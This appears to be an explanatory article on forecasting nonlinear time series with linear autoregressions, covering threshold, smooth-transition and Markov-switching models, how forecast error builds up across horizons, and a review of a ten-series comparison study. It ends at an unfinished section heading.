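# Why linear autoregressive forecasts hold up at short horizons and can fail at long ones when the series is nonlinear

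## Linear autoregressions, nonlinear series and the forecast horizon

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a country's unemployment rate each quarter or the number of lynx trapped each year. A linear autoregression predicts the next value in the series as a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the last few values. It is one of the oldest statistical models for forecasting time series and still among the most common. The British statistician George Udny Yule introduced it in 1927 while looking for a model of the sunspot cycle. Tong (2010), in *Threshold Models in Time Series Analysis*, finds Yule's choice of a linear model unsurprising because the theory of nonlinear oscillations was then at an early stage.

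US unemployment, an example in Tsay and Chen's *Why Should We Care About Nonlinearity?* (2019), rises quickly and falls slowly over a business cycle, which suggests that its dynamics differ between the two phases. A linear autoregression applies the same fixed weights in both. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead being forecast, and forecasters disagree about which horizons are affected.

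### The linear model and its forecasts

The simplest case, AR(1), uses only the latest value:

$$X_t = c + \phi X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\phi$ is the slope, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock with mean zero that past values do not help to predict linearly. An AR(p) uses the last $p$ values:

$$X_t = c + \phi_1 X_{t-1} + \phi_2 X_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p X_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

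Forecasters usually estimate the constant and the weights by least squares, choosing the ones that minimize the sum of squared one-step errors over the past record. For an AR(1), this amounts to plotting each value against the one before it and drawing the best-fitting straight line through the points. The fit uses only one-step errors, even if the forecaster later wants to forecast many steps ahead.

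To forecast more than one step ahead, the forecaster can feed each forecast back into the model as the latest value, which is called iterated forecasting. Suppose that $c = 2$ and $\phi = 0.8$, so the long-run mean of the series is $c/(1-\phi) = 10$. If the latest value is 20, the forecast is $2 + 0.8 \times 20 = 18$ for the next step and $2 + 0.8 \times 18 = 16.4$ for the one after. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the mean.

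The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome at a given horizon. Its square root (RMSFE) is in the same units as the series. The table gives the RMSFE assuming that the AR(1) is the true process and its shocks have variance 1.

| Steps ahead | Forecast | Distance from the mean | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
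| 2 | 16.40 | 6.40 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 15.12 | 5.12 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 14.10 | 4.10 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 13.28 | 3.28 | 1.57 |

Brockwell and Davis (2016), in *Stationary Processes*, derive the general formulas. With mean $\mu$ and shock variance $\sigma^2$, the forecast $h$ steps ahead of the value $X_n$ is $\mu + \phi^h (X_n - \mu)$, and its MSFE is $\sigma^2(1-\phi^{2h})/(1-\phi^2)$. As $h$ grows, the forecast approaches the mean and the MSFE approaches the variance of the series, which is 2.78 in this example (an RMSFE of 1.67). At long enough horizons, the latest value therefore adds no useful information to the forecast. Whether a horizon is long depends on how fast the series changes state, so five quarters may be long for a recession and short for an expansion.

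All of this assumes that the series has a mean to return to. A series is weakly stationary if its mean stays constant and the covariance between two of its values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Strict stationarity is more demanding because it requires the joint distribution of any set of values to stay the same when their times all shift by the same amount. An ordinary AR(1), with shocks uncorrelated with the past, is stationary only if the slope lies between −1 and 1.

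A nonlinear series can be stationary. It can move between booms and slumps forever, as long as the rule governing its moves stays the same. But a fixed nonlinear rule can look like a changing one. Tong (2013), in *Threshold models in time series analysis*, compares a series that jumps by 10 whenever its previous value has reached 3 with a series that jumps by 10 permanently at a fixed date. With standard normal shocks, the first series stays near 0 for a long while, crosses 3 by chance, and then almost never comes back, so it is nearly impossible to tell from a single record which rule produced the jump.

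### The best forecast and the best linear forecast

If the aim is a small MSFE, there is a known best forecast. It is the conditional mean, the average future value given what the forecaster knows now, which for a forecaster who has only the latest value is $m_h(x) = E(X_{n+h} \mid X_n = x)$. The MSFE of any other forecast $g$ from the same information exceeds the MSFE of the conditional mean by exactly the average squared distance between the two:

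$$E(X_{n+h} - g)^2 = E(X_{n+h} - m_h)^2 + E(m_h - g)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from future shocks, and no forecaster can remove it. The second term is the extra error from using the wrong function.

The best linear predictor is the linear function of past values with the smallest mean squared error. For a forecast from the latest value alone, it is $\mu + \rho(h)(X_n - \mu)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. Brockwell and Davis show that for a Gaussian series, one whose values are jointly normal, this predictor equals the conditional mean, so no other forecast from the same data has a smaller mean squared error. For other series the conditional mean may be nonlinear, and the linear forecast is then less accurate than the conditional mean.

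A linear forecast can do much worse than the best nonlinear one. The logistic map, $X_{t+1} = 4X_t(1-X_t)$, is a standard example of chaos. Anyone who knows the rule and the exact current value can compute the next value exactly. Yet for a typical starting point the autocorrelations of the series are zero at every nonzero lag, so the best linear forecast is always the mean, 0.5, whatever the current value. Its MSFE is 0.125, which equals the variance of the series.

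The conditional mean also gives the most useful definition of a nonlinear series for forecasting. A series is nonlinear in the mean if its conditional mean is not a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of past values. Tsay and Chen use a broader definition, under which a series is linear only if it is a weighted sum of independent shocks with identical distributions. In their example of weekly oil prices, a linear autoregression captured the correlations in the price changes well but missed the alternation between calm and turbulent periods, so they added a GARCH model, which lets the variance of the shocks change over time. The new model described the risk around the forecast better. It was nonlinear under the broader definition, but its equation for the mean stayed linear, and the two weights moved only from 0.197 and 0.153 to 0.227 and 0.117.

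### Threshold, smooth transition and Markov-switching models

A conditional mean can be nonlinear in endlessly many ways. The models that economists use most often divide the behaviour of a series into regimes, or states, each with its own fixed linear autoregression. These models differ in how the series moves from one regime to another.

In a self-exciting threshold autoregression (SETAR), the coefficients change when a past value of the series crosses a threshold $r$. With two regimes and one lag:

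$$X_t = \begin{cases} a_1 + b_1 X_{t-1} + \sigma_1\varepsilon_t & \text{if } X_{t-d} \le r \\ a_2 + b_2 X_{t-1} + \sigma_2\varepsilon_t & \text{if } X_{t-d} > r \end{cases}$$

The delay $d$ is the number of steps before crossing the threshold $r$ takes effect. When $d = 1$, the conditional mean one step ahead follows two straight lines, which either meet at $r$ or leave a jump there. To fit the model, the forecaster tries a range of thresholds, runs least squares separately on the observations on either side of each, and keeps the threshold with the smallest total squared error.

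The classic example is the Canadian lynx, whose numbers rise and fall over roughly ten years. The Australian statistician Pat Moran fitted a linear AR(2) to the logarithm of the annual catch in the MacKenzie River district from 1821 to 1934. Tong recounts that Moran noticed that the squared errors summed to 4.007 for years when the catch was below average and 1.781 for years when it was above. Moran concluded that nonlinear equations were needed to describe the dynamics. In *From patterns to processes*, Stenseth, Falck and colleagues analysed 21 lynx series and traced the nonlinearity to hunting success, which appears to differ between the phases when the population grows and those when it shrinks. A SETAR can represent this with separate equations for low and high numbers, and Tong places the threshold at around 1,000 animals trapped in a year.

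A smooth transition autoregression (STAR) replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. In the logistic version, a weight $F$ between 0 and 1 blends the two equations:

$$X_t = (a_1 + b_1 X_{t-1})(1 - F) + (a_2 + b_2 X_{t-1})F + \varepsilon_t, \qquad F = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(X_{t-1} - r)}}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how abrupt the change is. If $\gamma = 2$, the second equation has a weight of 0.12 when the series is one unit below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold and 0.88 one unit above it. If $\gamma = 20$, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between 0.1 units below the threshold and 0.1 units above it, and the model is nearly equivalent to a SETAR.

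The usual application is economic growth that behaves differently in expansions and recessions. Potter (1999), in *Nonlinear Time Series Modelling*, gives a practical argument for the smooth version. Statistical offices revise their figures, and a trivial revision that moves US output from just below the threshold to just above it may change a SETAR forecast a great deal. Tong points out, however, that few records contain enough observations near the threshold to show the shape of the transition, so the choice between the two models is often a matter of convenience.

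A Markov-switching model leaves the regime unobserved. The regime $S_t$ is 0 or 1, and it changes at random with fixed probabilities:

$$X_t = a_{S_t} + b_{S_t} X_{t-1} + \sigma_{S_t}\varepsilon_t$$

$$P(S_t = 1 \mid S_{t-1} = 1) = p, \qquad P(S_t = 0 \mid S_{t-1} = 0) = q$$

The econometrician James Hamilton made the approach popular in 1989 with a model of US output growth in which the mean growth rate switches while the autoregressive weights stay the same. According to Potter, Hamilton set out to model long swings in growth but instead found abrupt switches at the pace of the business cycle. The probability that a regime continues determines how long it lasts on average. An expansion with a 0.9 chance of continuing from one quarter to the next lasts an average of ten quarters, and a recession with a 0.75 chance lasts an average of four.

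In a SETAR, past values of the series determine the regime, whereas in a Markov-switching model the regime changes independently of the series. The forecaster using a Markov-switching model can only estimate each regime's probability from the data. Because that estimate is a nonlinear function of past values, the conditional mean is also nonlinear, even though each regime has a linear equation. All of these models reduce to a linear autoregression when the regimes share the same coefficients. Otherwise, forecasts beyond the first step or so generally need numerical methods, because feeding the model's output back into it no longer gives the conditional mean.

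### Why linear models became the default

In the 1970s and 1980s economists adopted the methods of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who had made fitting autoregressions and related linear models routine. They did so in large part because linear models were convenient. The best linear predictor requires only the mean and autocorrelations of a series, which a forecaster can estimate from a fairly short record, while the conditional mean may depend on the entire joint distribution. Linear models still dominated economic forecasting when Kock and Teräsvirta (2010) surveyed the field in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*.

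There was also a theorem behind the practice. Herman Wold had proved that any stationary series, apart from a component that its own past predicts perfectly, has the form

$$X_t = \mu + Z_t + \psi_1 Z_{t-1} + \psi_2 Z_{t-2} + \dots$$

where each $Z_t$ is the error of the best linear one-step forecast from the whole past. A low-order autoregression, perhaps with a few extra terms for past shocks, nearly always approximates this sum well. Since the theorem covers every stationary series, it can seem to make nonlinear models unnecessary.

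The shocks $Z_t$ in Wold's representation are uncorrelated but need not be independent. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, note that Wold's theorem applies even to chaotic series, where what linear analysis treats as noise may contain deterministic structure. Dependence can also arise in much simpler series. *Estimated Wold Representation and Spectral Density-Driven Bootstrap for Time Series* (2017) works through a moving average, a series that adds each shock to a multiple of the one before. If that multiple is 2, Wold's $Z_t$ equals the current shock plus 1.5 times the previous one, minus 0.75 times the one before that, and so on. Neighbouring values of $Z_t$ therefore depend on some of the same original shocks. The weights make their correlation zero, but some dependence remains unless the original shocks are Gaussian.

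Leftover dependence does not always help a forecaster. *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* (2026) cites financial returns that follow a GARCH process with mean zero: they are uncorrelated, so Wold's representation of them is trivial, yet they depend strongly on one another. That dependence concerns the size of the next movement and says nothing about its direction, so the best point forecast is still zero. Kock and Teräsvirta give an example in which the mean itself is predictable:

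$$y_t = \gamma\, y_{t-2}\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The values of this series are also uncorrelated, so the best linear forecast is always zero. But a forecaster who works out the latest shock from the observed values can predict $\gamma\, y_{t-1}\varepsilon_t$ for the next step. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and independent shocks of variance 1, this lowers the one-step MSFE from 1.56 to 1. The advantage disappears two steps ahead, because the forecast would depend on a shock that has not happened yet, and the best guess for that shock is zero.

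For a nonlinear series, a nonlinear forecast may be more accurate than a linear one at one step ahead but not at two, or it may be more accurate at every step, as with the logistic map when the starting value is known exactly. Real series are noisy and short, and it is not obvious which pattern they follow. At which horizons, if any, does a linear autoregression forecast a nonlinear series appreciably worse than a model that allows for the nonlinearity?

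One view is that the linear model does well for a step or two and fails further out because small errors in its one-step rule build up as the rule is iterated. Another is that nonlinear models forecast better in the first few steps, at least in some regimes, and the linear model catches up as all the forecasts settle towards the mean. A third is that the linear model forecasts about as well as nonlinear models at every horizon, because the nonlinearity in most real series is too weak, or too hard to estimate, for modelling it to improve a forecast.

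## How the error of a linear forecast builds up

When a forecaster iterates a linear model, small one-step errors add up under some conditions and largely cancel under others. On most stationary series, their effect eventually disappears. The view that linear forecasts fail at long horizons depends on these errors adding up. These results follow from the definitions of the conditional mean and the iterated forecast, so the forecaster can work them out exactly before looking at any data.

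### Noise, gap and estimation error

Let $f_h(x)$ be the iterated linear forecast $h$ steps ahead when the latest value is $x$, and let $m_h(x)$ be the conditional mean. As with any forecast, the MSFE of $f_h$ is the MSFE of $m_h$, which comes entirely from noise, plus the average squared gap between the two forecasts, $E(m_h - f_h)^2$.

Estimating the coefficients adds a further error, because a different stretch of data would have given different coefficients. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, divide the MSFE into noise, squared bias and estimation variance. They give fitting a linear model to a nonlinear series as one example of what causes bias. They also separate the bias that would remain with perfectly estimated coefficients from the bias due to a short record. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous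 Horizon Forecasting*, divide the error in the same way. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, use the term "structural gap" for the part that would remain with perfect estimation.

Noise depends only on the process, but in a nonlinear series it can vary with the current state, so some states are harder to forecast from than others, whatever the model. Ben Taieb and Atiya derive an approximation for two steps ahead. If the true one-step rule is nearly linear around the expected next value and has slope $s$ there, the two-step noise is about $\sigma^2(1+s^2)$, which is $1.25\sigma^2$ for a slope of 0.5 and $1.81\sigma^2$ for a slope of 0.9. Curvature in the rule adds to this noise.

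Estimation variance can exceed the squared bias. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts*, simulated one linear and one nonlinear series and forecast them with neural networks and with a linear autoregression plus small nonlinear corrections. The estimation variance was roughly ten times the squared bias with 50 or 100 observations and about three times with 400. A poor forecast from a short record may therefore have little to do with the form of the model.

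At one step ahead, the gap between the linear forecast and the conditional mean is often small compared with the noise. For quarterly changes in US unemployment, Tsay and Chen report a one-step RMSFE of 0.2166 percentage points for a linear autoregression and 0.2147 for a threshold model, over 69 forecasts. If the threshold model gave the exact conditional mean, these figures would imply a typical gap of about 0.03 points against a typical error of 0.21. It probably does not, because its errors averaged −0.10 when the latest quarter was in one regime and 0.10 when it was in the other, whereas the linear model's averaged 0.01 and 0.02. Still, such a close one-step comparison makes a large misfit at that horizon unlikely, so any serious failure of the linear model would have to develop at longer horizons.

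### From the one-step misfit to the gap at horizon h

Suppose that the conditional mean one step ahead depends only on the latest value, and that the record is long enough to pin down the constant and the slope of the AR(1). The series then has the form

$$X_{t+1} = c + \phi X_t + \delta(X_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\delta(x) = m_1(x) - c - \phi x$ is the one-step misfit, the difference between the true conditional mean and the linear forecast when the latest value is $x$. The shock $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ has mean zero whatever the past values were. The equation is exact because $\delta$ can have any shape.

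Now take the average of both sides $h$ steps ahead, given that the latest value is $x$. Let $D_j(x) = E[\delta(X_{t+j}) \mid X_t = x]$ be the misfit expected $j$ steps from now, so that $D_0(x) = \delta(x)$. The conditional mean and the linear forecast obey

$$m_h(x) = c + \phi\, m_{h-1}(x) + D_{h-1}(x)$$

$$f_h(x) = c + \phi\, f_{h-1}(x)$$

Subtracting the linear forecast from the conditional mean gives a rule for the gap $g_h(x) = m_h(x) - f_h(x)$:

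$$g_h(x) = \phi\, g_{h-1}(x) + D_{h-1}(x), \qquad g_0(x) = 0$$

At one step the gap is just the current misfit, $\delta(x)$. At two steps it is $\phi\,\delta(x) + D_1(x)$, and at three it is $\phi^2\delta(x) + \phi D_1(x) + D_2(x)$. In general,

$$g_h(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \phi^k D_{h-1-k}(x)$$

Each step multiplies the existing gap by the slope and adds a new misfit. The same formula holds for an AR(p) if $\phi^k$ is replaced by the linear model's response to a one-unit shock after $k$ steps. The misfit must then be a function of all the values that the conditional mean depends on.

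Ben Taieb and Atiya derive an expression for the two-step error of any one-step model, linear or not, by approximating the true rule and the model with their slopes and curvatures. In this expression, the first error is multiplied by the model's slope, and extra terms account for curvature. A linear model has the same slope everywhere and no curvature. Ben Taieb and Hyndman conclude that errors spread from step to step only to a limited extent in a linear model, whereas a nonlinear model amplifies them wherever it is steep. Iteration is therefore risky for nonlinear models too, and sometimes riskier than for linear ones.

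In the simplest case, the misfit stays at 0.1 and the slope is 0.9. The gap at horizon $h$ is then $0.1(1-0.9^h)/(1-0.9)$, which equals $1-0.9^h$. The table compares this gap with the noise when the shocks have variance 1.

| Steps ahead | Gap | Squared gap | Noise | Increase in RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 3.43 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4.62 | 4.5% |
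| 20 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 5.19 | 7.2% |

One step ahead, the misfit barely raises the RMSFE. By step 20, the gap is nearly nine times as large. Because the MSFE depends on the square of the gap, the misfit's contribution to it has grown 77-fold, while the noise's contribution has grown about fivefold. If the misfit lasted forever, the gap would settle at 1, and the RMSFE would be 9% higher than it would be without the misfit.

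With a constant misfit of 0.1, the gap between the forecast and the series levels off at $0.1/(1-\phi)$, which is 0.2 when the slope $\phi$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.99. When the slope is exactly 1, the gap never levels off and widens by 0.1 at every step. A small misfit can therefore do more harm when the series is persistent. Such a misfit can have sources other than nonlinearity. According to *Forecasting unstable processes*, choosing the wrong number of lags also leads to errors that grow in long-range iterated forecasts.

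### When misfits add up and when they cancel

If the forecaster fitted the line by least squares, the misfit cannot be 0.1 everywhere, because least squares would have raised the constant by 0.1. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) divide the outcome into the best-fitting line, a nonlinearity and noise. The nonlinearity, which corresponds to the misfit $\delta$, averages zero over the data and is uncorrelated with the predictor. Both properties follow from least squares, whatever the true relationship is. The misfit must therefore change sign at least twice over the range of the series, unless it is zero throughout.

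But least squares guarantees this balance only over the whole range, and a forecast covers only the values the series is likely to visit in the next $h$ steps. If the series is likely to stay where the misfit is mostly positive, the expected misfits add up much as they do in the table. If it moves quickly through the whole range, positive and negative misfits soon offset one another.

A very simple SETAR shows both effects. Let the shocks be standard normal, and let

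$$X_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 2 + \varepsilon_{t+1} & \text{if } X_t > 0 \\ -2 + \varepsilon_{t+1} & \text{if } X_t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The series fluctuates around 2 until a large shock takes it below zero, and then it fluctuates around −2. The chance of crossing is 2.3% per step, so a regime lasts 44 steps on average. The least-squares line has a constant of zero and a slope of 0.807. Its misfit averages 0.37 in the upper regime and −0.37 in the lower one. The overall average is zero because the series spends half its time in each.

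In this model, each step multiplies the difference between the probabilities of the two regimes by 0.9545, so the conditional mean $h$ steps after a positive value is exactly $2 \times 0.9545^{h-1}$. The iterated linear forecast is $0.807^h$ times the latest value, which is 2 in the table.

| Steps ahead | Conditional mean | Linear forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
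| 5 | 1.66 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The accumulation formula gives the same numbers. The first misfit is 0.39 and the expected misfit at the next step is 0.30, so the gap after two steps is $0.807 \times 0.39 + 0.30$, or 0.61. The expected misfits stay positive because the series will probably still be in the upper regime. The linear forecast falls towards zero, the mean of the series, even though the series spends little time near zero. The gap is widest at nine steps and then narrows as the current regime becomes less informative about the future.

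If the shocks were larger, the series would switch regimes more often and the misfits would have less time to add up. With a shock standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the chance of switching is 31% per step, and a regime lasts just over three steps on average. The expected misfit then shrinks by more than 60% at each further step. Five steps is therefore a long horizon for this version of the series, although it is a short one when the standard deviation is 1.

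Part of the gap comes from iterating the one-step linear forecast. A linear forecast fitted directly to outcomes ten steps ahead would multiply the latest value by 0.53, while the iterated forecast multiplies it by 0.12. The table therefore describes an iterated AR(1), and other linear forecasts of the same series would do better.

### The gap at very long horizons

The narrowing in the table is typical of stationary series in which the distribution of values far ahead no longer depends on the latest value. Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, assume a strong version of this property, called geometric ergodicity, in which the influence of the latest value shrinks at least as fast as $r^h$ for some fixed $r$ below 1.

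The gap then closes for two reasons. The expected misfit $D_j(x)$ approaches the average misfit over the whole range, which least squares makes zero. And if the slope $\phi$ is between −1 and 1, misfits from the early steps, when the starting point still mattered, have been multiplied by $\phi$ so many times that they have nearly vanished. In other words, the conditional mean and the linear forecast both return to the series mean, $\mu$. The linear forecast does so because a zero average misfit implies $\mu = c + \phi\mu$, which makes its long-run value, $c/(1-\phi)$, equal to $\mu$. Exact cycles and noise-free chaos are exceptions, since a forecaster who knows the rule and the starting value can keep predicting them.

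Past some horizon, then, the two forecasts are equally uninformative. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (2007) describes a maximum horizon beyond which forecasts of a stationary variable contain no more information than its unconditional mean. Meteorologists do not usually publish forecasts beyond that point, but economists had little shared knowledge of where it was for their own variables.

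A closing gap can hide how little the linear forecast captures of what is still predictable. For a stationary series, the variance splits into noise and predictable variation at every horizon:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = E(X_{t+h} - m_h)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(m_h)$$

The predictable variation, $\operatorname{Var}(m_h)$, measures how much the conditional mean changes with the latest value. The share of it that the linear forecast captures is

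$$1 - \frac{E(m_h - f_h)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(m_h)}$$

The next table gives these quantities for the two-regime series, with shocks of variance 1. It averages over all starting values, weighted by how often they occur, whereas the previous table used only 2.

| Steps ahead | Noise | Average squared gap | Squared gap as a percentage of noise | Share of predictable variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
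| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 75% | 81% |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 55% | 79% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.05 | 47% | 62% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 1.18 | 36% | 32% |
| 20 | 4.32 | 0.64 | 15% | 7% |

The linear model's average squared gap is largest around ten steps. Its extra error as a percentage of noise is largest at the first step and falls from there. The share of the predictable variation that it captures falls throughout, reaching 7% at 20 steps, when the gap is closing. Whether a linear forecast "fails late" therefore depends partly on the measure, and studies that report only the ratio of one model's MSFE to another's can miss a large proportional loss of predictability when there is little to lose.

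The loss at the first step is large mainly because the linear forecast responds to every fluctuation of the latest value, although fluctuations within a regime carry no information about the next value. This response accounts for 0.61 of the 0.75. The other 0.14 is the square of the average misfit within each regime, which is 0.37 in size. As the forecaster iterates the model to ten steps, the contribution of the response fades quickly to 0.01, while the part due to the regime itself grows from 0.14 to 1.17. Errors therefore build up in this series faster than the noise does, but in the total MSFE the rapid fading of the other part outweighs this effect.

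The effect of an error in the estimated slope also fades at long horizons on a stationary series, provided the estimated slope is less than 1 in size. If a series is 10 units above its mean, with a true slope of 0.90 and an estimated slope of 0.92, the forecasts from the two slopes differ by 0.20 after one step, by 0.86 after ten and by 0.10 after fifty. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) argues that the feedback in an iterated forecast compounds errors exponentially, so that even a small bias in the slope makes a daily model diverge over a year, but this happens only if the estimated slope is greater than 1 in size. With a true slope of 0.99 and an estimate of 1.01, the forecast for day 365 is 38 times as far from the mean as the latest value, while the conditional mean has moved 97% of the way back to it.

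### Forecasts outside the range of the data

The gap need not close when the series moves into territory that the data did not cover. Growth towards a ceiling is a common case. Suppose that a quantity $x$, measured as a fraction of its ceiling, follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

While $x$ is small, $1 - x$ is close to 1 and the quantity grows by almost 10% per step. A forecaster who has seen only this early phase might use the linear rule $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$. In the table, both rules start at 0.05 and run without shocks.

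| Steps ahead | True value | Linear forecast | Excess of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0548 | 0.0550 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.130 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.266 | 0.336 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.493 | 0.872 | 77% |
| 40 | 0.728 | 2.263 | 211% |

After 40 steps the true value is 0.73, still below the ceiling, while the linear forecast is more than twice the ceiling. The misfit at each step is $-0.1x^2$, so it is always negative and grows in size as the quantity grows, from 0.00025 at the first step to 0.05 at the last. The final gap between the forecast and the true value is 1.54. The sizes of the 40 misfits add up to 0.54 of that gap, and the other 1.00 arises because the slope enlarges earlier misfits by 10% at every step.

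Estimating the line more accurately would not help much. A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to values between 0 and 0.05, must have a slope between 1.095 and 1.1. Even a slope of 1.095 gives a forecast of 1.89 after 40 steps.

Buja and colleagues explain why nonlinearity is hard to detect in the early data. A linear approximation works better over a narrow range, so a model can look correctly specified simply because the data vary little. For the growth rule, if the data are spread evenly, the largest misfit of the least-squares line is proportional to the square of the range. It is 0.017 when the data run from 0 to 1, 0.00017 when they run from 0 to 0.1, and about 0.00004 when they run from 0 to 0.05. In a record of ordinary length, shocks with a standard deviation of only 0.001 would hide a misfit as small as the last.

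The fitted line also depends on where the data lie, as Buja and colleagues show for any nonlinear conditional mean. Values spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 give a slope of 1.09 and a forecast that grows without limit. Values spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 give a slope of 0.92 and a long-run mean of 1.008. Starting from 0.8, the second line's forecast stays within 0.01 of the true value at every horizon. The series is equally nonlinear in both cases, but in the second it stays within the range used to fit the line.

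A nonlinear model fitted to the early data has the same problem, because the ceiling barely shows in those data. The forecaster would need to know the form of the growth rule or the height of the ceiling from some other source. Flexible nonlinear models can even make the forecasts worse. Kock and Teräsvirta warn that autoregressions estimated with squares and higher powers of past values are generally explosive, and of little use for forecasting except perhaps in the very short run.

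## The case that linear models win early and nonlinear models win late

A small one-step misfit can grow large over several steps, so a linear model could forecast a nonlinear series well at first and poorly later. Some forecasters believe this usually happens in practice. Terui and van Dijk (2002), in *Combined forecasts from linear and nonlinear time series models*, write that nonlinear models perform well in long-term forecasting, while a linear model dominates in the short run. They treat this as an empirical regularity and a reason to combine the two kinds of forecast, though they cite no study that established it.

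The view is plausible. Over one step, most series move so little that a straight line describes the change well enough. A threshold or smooth transition model has more coefficients to estimate, and the extra estimation error may outweigh its small improvement in fit. Over longer horizons, the series has time to reach the levels where nonlinear effects matter, such as a ceiling on growth or a force that pulls an exchange rate back after a large departure. A model that includes these effects should then forecast better, if the data were good enough to estimate them.

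### Ten series with ten values held out

Terui and van Dijk compared a linear autoregression, a threshold model and an exponential autoregression on ten series. In the exponential autoregression, each weight has the form $\phi_i + \pi_i e^{-\gamma Y_{t-d}^2}$, so it changes gradually with the distance of a past value from the mean. The series were the Canadian lynx, annual sunspot numbers, six annual US economic series ending in 1970, and monthly US unemployment and industrial production. Tests had rejected linearity for all the economic series. They set aside the last ten values of each series, fitted the models to the rest and forecast up to ten steps ahead.

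The table gives results for three of the series. Each figure is a model's RMSFE divided by that of a combined forecast, so only comparisons within a column for the same series are meaningful.

| Series | Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | Linear | 0.285 | 2.452 | 2.859 | 2.542 |
| | Threshold | 3.368 | 1.487 | 1.632 | 1.302 |
| | Exponential | 2.574 | 1.124 | 1.624 | 1.334 |
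| Velocity of money | Linear | 0.954 | 1.472 | 1.457 | 1.402 |
| | Threshold | 1.245 | 0.924 | 0.902 | 0.784 |
| | Exponential | 1.742 | 1.125 | 0.554 | 0.364 |
| Consumer prices | Linear | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 1.210 |
| | Threshold | 0.698 | 3.658 | 1.965 | 1.345 |
| | Exponential | 1.574 | 3.521 | 2.254 | 1.965 |

For sunspots and the velocity of money (how often a dollar changes hands in a year), the linear model was the best of the three at the first step and the worst at every later one. For consumer prices, by contrast, the threshold model was best at the first step, and the linear model was best from the second step to the tenth.

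The pattern is weak across all ten series. The linear model was the best of the three at the first step on five series (sunspots, velocity, annual industrial production, stock prices and unemployment), and at least one nonlinear model had overtaken it on all five by the tenth step. But on three others (lynx, consumer prices and monthly industrial production), a nonlinear model was best at the first step and the linear model was best at the tenth. Three equally good models would each come first on about a third of the series by chance, so five out of ten at the first step and three out of ten at the tenth are unremarkable. The pattern is slightly stronger when the linear model is compared only with the threshold model. The linear model then had the smaller error on seven series at the first step and the larger error on six at the tenth.

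Ten held-out values provide little evidence about long horizons. If every forecast starts at or after the end of the fitting data, ten values allow ten one-step forecasts but only one ten-step forecast. Terui and van Dijk do not state how many forecasts they averaged for each figure, and they report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

The table's most striking figure is for the first step on sunspots, where the threshold model's error was twelve times the linear model's, but this may well come from one lucky forecast. Over the data used for fitting, the linear model was slightly worse, with a standard error of 14.4 against 12.4 for the threshold model. Two models with independent errors of similar size would produce a ratio this lopsided about one time in twenty for a single pair of errors, but practically never over ten pairs. The consumer price results also jump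 at later steps, with the linear model's relative error going from 0.965 at step seven to 0.147 at step eight and 1.320 at step nine.

### Combining the forecasts

If linear models are better early and nonlinear ones late, a forecaster could gain by relying on each where it is strong. Terui and van Dijk's combined forecast is a regression of the series on the forecasts of the three models, which are $L_t$ (linear), $T_t$ (threshold) and $E_t$ (exponential):

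$$Y_t = \beta_{0,t} + \beta_{L,t} L_t + \beta_{T,t} T_t + \beta_{E,t} E_t + v_t$$

The weights are fixed in one version and drift over time as random walks in the other. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking changing quantities, updates the drifting weights after each new value. The weights need not sum to one. The regression also includes a constant term because forecasts from nonlinear models are sometimes biased several steps ahead.

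On the lynx series, the version with drifting weights had a smaller error than any single model at every horizon. On velocity, however, the exponential model alone had an error only 36% as large at ten steps.

However, this success does little to show whether linear models win early and nonlinear models win late. When Terui and van Dijk forecast from a given date, they keep the weights at their latest estimates for all ten steps, so the linear model cannot get more weight at short horizons than at long ones. The estimated weights do not favour the linear model at short horizons either. They are based on how well the models fit past data one step ahead, and on six of the ten series the linear forecast's weight was never significantly different from zero. But flexible models tend to fit past data better whether or not they forecast better, so these weights are only weak evidence against the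 view that linear models win early.

### Tong's sunspot forecasts

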